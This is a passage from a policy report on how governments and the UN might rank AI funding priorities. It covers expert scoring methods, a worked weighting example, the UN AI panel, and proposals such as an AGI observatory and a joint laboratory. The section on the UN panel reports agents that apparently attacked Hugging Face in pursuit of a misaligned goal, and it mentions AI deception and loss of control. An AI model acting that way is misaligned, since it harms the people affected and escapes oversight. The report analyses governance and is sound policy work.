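The governments would then weight each criterion by how much it matters to them and calculate a weighted total for each project. They would still need to discuss the results, because an average can hide serious disagreement. A project that half the experts score ten and the other half score zero has the same average as one that every expert scores five.

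Finally, ministers would decide what to fund and set a date to review the decision. They could depart from the ranking if they explained why. The review should come within about a year for AI, since a new general model might make one of the projects pointless.

### The method that health researchers use

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which began as part of the Global Forum for Health Research in Geneva. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, 15 experts from different fields developed the method in 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007, with World Bank funding. Organisers start by defining the health problem, the people affected, the timescale, the expected returns and how much risk funders will accept.

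*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* explains how CHNRI divides the work among three groups. Funders and policymakers choose the context and the criteria. Technical experts propose research ideas and score them independently. People from wider society then agree on how much weight each criterion gets. This division would suit AI well, because an engineer may know best whether a protein model works but has no special authority on whether treating sick children now matters more than preventing a possible disaster later.

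In a typical exercise, experts answer simple questions about each idea, such as whether poor countries could afford the resulting treatment. A yes counts as 1, a no as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5. Experts skip questions they know too little about. If 40 people say yes, ten say no and ten are undecided, the idea scores 75% on that question. The organisers also report how much the experts agreed.

The method can include many people. *Research priorities in maternal and neonatal health in Africa* describes an exercise with more than 900 experts, in which outside stakeholders set the weights. It can also be slow. In *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan*, the organisers identified their experts in April 2022 and analysed the survey in February 2024. If an AI exercise took that long and finished today, it would have started before general models won gold medals at the International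 Mathematical Olympiad.

Even a careful procedure gives its organisers a good deal of power. *Ethics and health research priority setting* points out that most formal methods are deliberately incomplete and leave the choice of criteria at least partly to the organisers or participants. A committee that omitted "risk of catastrophe" from its criteria could hold a fair vote without ever considering AGI monitoring on its merits.

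### How three AI exercises worked

For its study of AGI, the Millennium Project asked 55 AGI experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia 22 questions. It turned their answers into a list of possible regulations and global governance models, which 299 people from 47 countries then rated. Glenn says the raters included diplomats, international lawyers, philosophers, scientists and futurists.

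The second group made the study much more international, but its members rated a list based on the first group's answers. The study also covered how to govern AGI, not whether AGI should take priority over other problems. It may be a good guide to which AGI rules experts prefer, but it can't show that a health ministry should care more about AGI than about faulty diagnostic software.

The organisers of a 2025 conference in Singapore used discussion instead of ratings to set research priorities. A planning committee of eight drafted a list from the International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Singapore Consensus*). More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented, and the committee revised the draft several times. The participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese institutions.

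The resulting document groups research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies work that competitors could share without giving away much of an advantage, such as methods for verifying what an AI system does. Boeing and Airbus already cooperate on safety in this way. The participants looked for points of broad agreement and did not rank the topics, so the document would be little help to a research council that could fund only one of the three areas. They also left out policy research and concentrated on general-purpose AI.

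The most explicit scoring appears in a July 2026 agenda for AI security, which covers matters such as protecting models from theft and limiting what AI agents can do. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, started with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. They then calculated

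cost-effectiveness = average importance / [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)].

The last term gives less credit to a project that others are already working on. If three groups are already writing a safety standard, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit. The rule is crude because the fourth group might be much better than the others, but it directs money towards neglected work.

The rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness were very different. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. An online collection of security guidance scored only 8.75 for importance but had the highest cost-effectiveness score, 2.29. A government with plenty of money and staff might reasonably start with the deterrence strategy, while a small charity might start with the online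 collection.

A one-point change in a single expert's rating could reorder the top of the list. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how they had described each rating to the experts. If all 14 experts rated a project, one of them moving from 4 to 5 would add 6.4 points to its average, more than the 5.9 points that separate first place from fifth. It would therefore be safer to treat the leading projects as a group than to rely on their exact order.

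None of these exercises put a cancer test, a shared general model and AGI monitoring on the same list. Each had a fixed subject before the experts began, so none can show which kind of AI should come first.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented to show how such a comparison would work. Scores are out of ten, and higher is always better, so an 8 for "low cost" means the project is cheap.

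| Project | Near-term benefit | Low cost | Reduction of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and farming tools | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Shared general model | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| AGI monitoring | 1 | 7 | 8 |

A government that cares most about immediate needs might choose weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The health and farming tools would then score (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 1) = 6.6. A government more worried about catastrophe might choose 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

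| Project | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and farming tools | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared general model | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| AGI monitoring | 4.2 | 6.4 |

The two governments agree on every score but disagree about what to fund first. If they kept the weight for cost at 0.2, monitoring would rank above the tools once the weight for catastrophic risk passed about 0.41. Discussing whether that weight should be above 0.41 would help them more than exchanging further evidence about crop disease.

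New facts can also change the result. If an investigation showed that companies would hide their most dangerous work from the monitors, experts might cut monitoring's score for risk from 8 to 3. Monitoring's total with the second set of weights would then fall to 3.4, and even the more worried government would put the tools first.

The shared general model can't rank first on these three criteria, whatever the weights. But the criteria leave out long-term benefit, which is the main reason people give for building general AI. Suppose the governments added it, scored the tools 3, the general model 9 and monitoring 2 on it, and used weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The general model would then come first with 5.6, ahead of the tools with 5.1 and monitoring with 3.9. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the criteria, so the governments should agree on them before anyone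 sees a score.

Real estimates can depend just as much on who supplies the numbers. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared AGI safety research with preparing to feed people after a collapse of the power grid. One version of its model, based partly on a poll at a conference about effective charity, gave 88% confidence that preparation would still be the better use of money after $30 million had been spent on it. A version using estimates from one of the paper's researchers gave about 50%. Both versions gave about 99% for the first money spent, so that result depended much less on who supplied the numbers.

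A fund also doesn't have to spend everything on its top-ranked priority. AGI monitoring is fairly cheap in this example, so 20 governments with $100 million could probably pay for a monitoring team and still spend most of the money on tools.

### What the UN has produced

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the General Assembly appointed the 40 panel members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. They serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. The panel reviews evidence but can't set rules or tell governments which policy to adopt, and it doesn't cover military AI.

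In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that task-specific AI has measurable benefits if people define the task clearly, have the data for it and plan how their institutions will use the system. The panel considered general-purpose systems more flexible but said they pose different problems for governments. Its findings support part of the case for task-specific tools, but it did not rank them above general ones and has no mandate to do so.

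The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, from laws to voluntary promises, and said that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. An international ranking of AI policies would therefore have to rely heavily on expert judgement. Scores for particular tools could be more reliable, because researchers can run trials of them.

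Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on July 6–7, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs found:

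- AI could greatly help development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Unequal access to computing, data and skills requires investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept this list, because it includes no trade-offs. It also has no budget. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, asked for international commitments with financing and measurable progress. At the launch of the panel's report, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, promised proposals to help countries build their capacity (United Nations, 2026). The next Dialogue will be in New York on May 3–4, 2027.

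In January the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue take on the more ambitious job of identifying priorities and turning them into a roadmap for action. That would require more political agreement than the UN now has. The General Assembly created both bodies by consensus, but in November 2026 one of its committees voted on a draft resolution about the UN's role in discussing AI. The EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that 79 countries voted in favour, 57 against and 47 abstained, after objections from the United States and the EU. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Russia introduced the draft, so the vote may partly reflect opposition to Russia.

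### Whether the UN panel neglects AGI

*The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026), an April opinion piece in the Fair Observer, argued that the panel covers AI in general when AGI is the urgent danger. It asked Guterres to make AGI the panel's main subject and to have its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, start a working group. Glenn made a similar request in May. His slides reproduce a message in which Bengio regretted that the panel had no AGI working group, though one group was studying misalignment and related security problems. Bengio expected the panel to mention deception by AI but not that this deception could lead to a loss of control.

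Later work by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addresses much of this. In its July report, the panel warned that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In September it devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, examining the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, explains that three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

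So the panel is studying the dangers that worry Glenn, mostly under the name of AI agents. This may even help, since members can examine what an agent did without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for somebody to track progress towards AGI continuously, because a panel of part-time scientists who publish a yearly report and occasional briefs could easily miss a rapid change between meetings.

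### Six proposed institutions

Glenn wants a special session of the General Assembly to discuss an AGI observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) add proposals for a joint laboratory and for agreements to spread AI's benefits. These agreements could include a pooled fund for task-specific tools. The funding column lists plausible sources, not commitments.

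| Proposal | Task | Powers | Possible funding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI observatory | Track progress and warn governments | Publishes findings | UN budget or donations | Companies keep their best evidence secret |
| Certification | Check systems against agreed safety standards | Can refuse a certificate | Fees from developers | Nobody has a reliable test of alignment |
| Framework convention | Set common goals, with detailed rules to follow | Binds countries that ratify it | Members' contributions | Slow negotiations |
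| UN agency | Set standards and check that countries follow them | Whatever its members grant | Members' contributions | Countries may refuse inspections |
| Joint laboratory | Develop the riskiest permitted AI | Possibly the sole right to do so | Billions from governments | Companies and rival states would have to stop |
| Pooled fund | Pay for tools, data and tests that many countries need | Chooses projects and sets conditions | Governments and foundations | Donors may favour their own projects |

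An observatory would be the easiest of the AGI proposals to start. Anthropic has estimated how much of its research Claude leads, but outsiders can't compare that figure with OpenAI's or Google's. An observatory could define one measure and ask every laboratory to report it. Without legal powers, it would rely on them to cooperate, although a company's refusal to answer would also be useful information.

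Certification is harder because tests of model behavior are poor. An inspector can check that a company protects its model from theft, but can't yet certify that the model will behave well in every situation. Developers would also pay their certifiers, which would give the certifiers a reason to be lenient. Governments could reduce that incentive by assigning certifiers instead of letting companies choose them.

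In a framework convention, countries agree on general goals first and add binding details later in separate treaties called protocols. The speed of this process varies. Countries signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed to limit the chemicals that damage it only two years later. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets didn't take effect until 2005. As with the ozone problem, only a few companies are involved in AGI, but they have no obvious substitute for their product and expect enormous profits from it.

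Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest sorting AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI. Countries would prohibit extremely dangerous AI until adequate safeguards existed. Most medical and farming tools would fall into the lowest level, but a specialised model that designs toxic molecules might not.

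The joint laboratory is the most difficult part. If companies could keep building the same systems elsewhere, the laboratory would be another competitor, and governments would have to spend heavily to keep up. If it had a monopoly, whoever ran it would have extraordinary power. A smaller laboratory for shared safety research would avoid both problems. It could begin with the verification methods that participants in Singapore thought competitors might share.

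A pooled fund would be much less ambitious. Twenty ministries that needed the same 50,000 labelled crop photographs could split a bill of $250,000 and pay $12,500 each. They would still have to test the resulting tool on local plants and phones. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention one unusual source of money, a promise by AI companies to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1% of the world's economic output (more than $1 trillion a year). With a threshold that high, the promise wouldn't provide any money soon.

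### Who takes part and who profits

Most countries have had little say in AI governance so far. Mills cites a finding by the UN's earlier advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major initiatives. The Global Dialogue is much more representative, but attending doesn't guarantee influence over its conclusions. A small country may send one diplomat, who has to discuss technical questions with another country's delegation of specialists.

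Giving each country one vote would help small countries, but a majority that excluded the United States would have little control over American companies. Giving votes in proportion to money would keep large donors involved but would let them outvote the countries that need the tools. A pooled fund could use a compromise based on the CHNRI method, in which member countries have an equal say in how the criteria are weighted and independent experts score the projects. Farmers, patients and workers should also help set the weights, since a finance minister may not know how a lost harvest affects a family.

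Experts can have a stake in the priorities they recommend. Three of the people who wrote the AI security agenda worked for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems. Auditing and advanced security testing ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness, and Irregular could profit if governments acted on that ranking. The agenda discloses this, and RAND sent the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for signs of bias. The workshop's importance scores came from a wider group, so the conflict doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. A funder should still check whether the ranking holds without the scores of anyone who stands to gain from it.

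Although the UN panel requires its members to disclose their interests, Ahmed (2026) alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have worked for the companies or taken their money. A stricter panel could let people with these ties give evidence and answer questions but not score projects that would benefit them or their funders.

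Governments can also distort the results. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that scientists need freedom from political influence, but governments need assessments that take political realities into account. He warns that institutions lose authority when they fail to balance the two. Keeping the scores and the weights separate should help, since a government that dislikes a result can argue for different weights without asking scientists to change their findings.

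### When a great power refuses

President Trump has rejected international control of AI. The panel's report cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. So an international agency that couldn't inspect American data centres would miss most of the places where somebody might build AGI.

China says it supports a central role for the UN but is also building its own organisation. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatory countries. Poorer countries might benefit if China and the United States competed to offer them better tools. But two sets of safety rules would make it easier for a developer to choose the weaker one.

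The proposals differ greatly in how much they depend on either country taking part. A pooled fund could work without either, because 20 willing governments can buy crop tools themselves. An observatory could still use public information, such as chip sales and test results. Certification could have some effect if enough large buyers insisted on it. A joint laboratory with a monopoly on dangerous research would fail if either country stayed out.

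Supporters of stronger institutions have proposed ways to start small. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of countries adopt the safety protocol first, though they want it to apply everywhere eventually. Glenn's slides suggest both a "Committee of the Willing" to study a UN agency and a model law that national parliaments could use to license AGI. The model law seems more practical, because a country can adopt it without waiting for others. It would do the most good in the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

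### Whether one body should handle both investment and risk

There are good reasons to put both jobs in one organisation. Few people understand frontier AI well, and two international bodies would compete to hire them. Benefits can also persuade countries to accept rules. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A country with no frontier developers might accept inspections of its data centres more readily if it also got useful medical tools.

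An organisation that promotes a technology may be reluctant to restrict it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, when Congress split those jobs between two agencies after years of complaints that safety had suffered. An AI body that had spent billions on a shared general model would find it similarly hard to announce that the model was unsafe.

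Funding projects and regulating safety also suit different methods. A fund can rank projects by score, pay for the best and learn from the failures. A safety regulator would do better to set a limit on acceptable risk and apply it before anyone calculates the benefits, because a weighted average can let a large benefit to farmers cancel out a serious chance of catastrophe.

One solution is for separate bodies to make funding and safety decisions using the same evidence. The UN panel could supply the same assessments to everyone, a pooled fund could choose projects, and a different body could set safety limits without depending on the fund for its budget. The convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose could accommodate this, since it would have separate protocols for sharing benefits and for public safety. Countries could then start the fund while still negotiating about AGI, so a deadlock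 over inspections wouldn't delay projects such as a cancer test.
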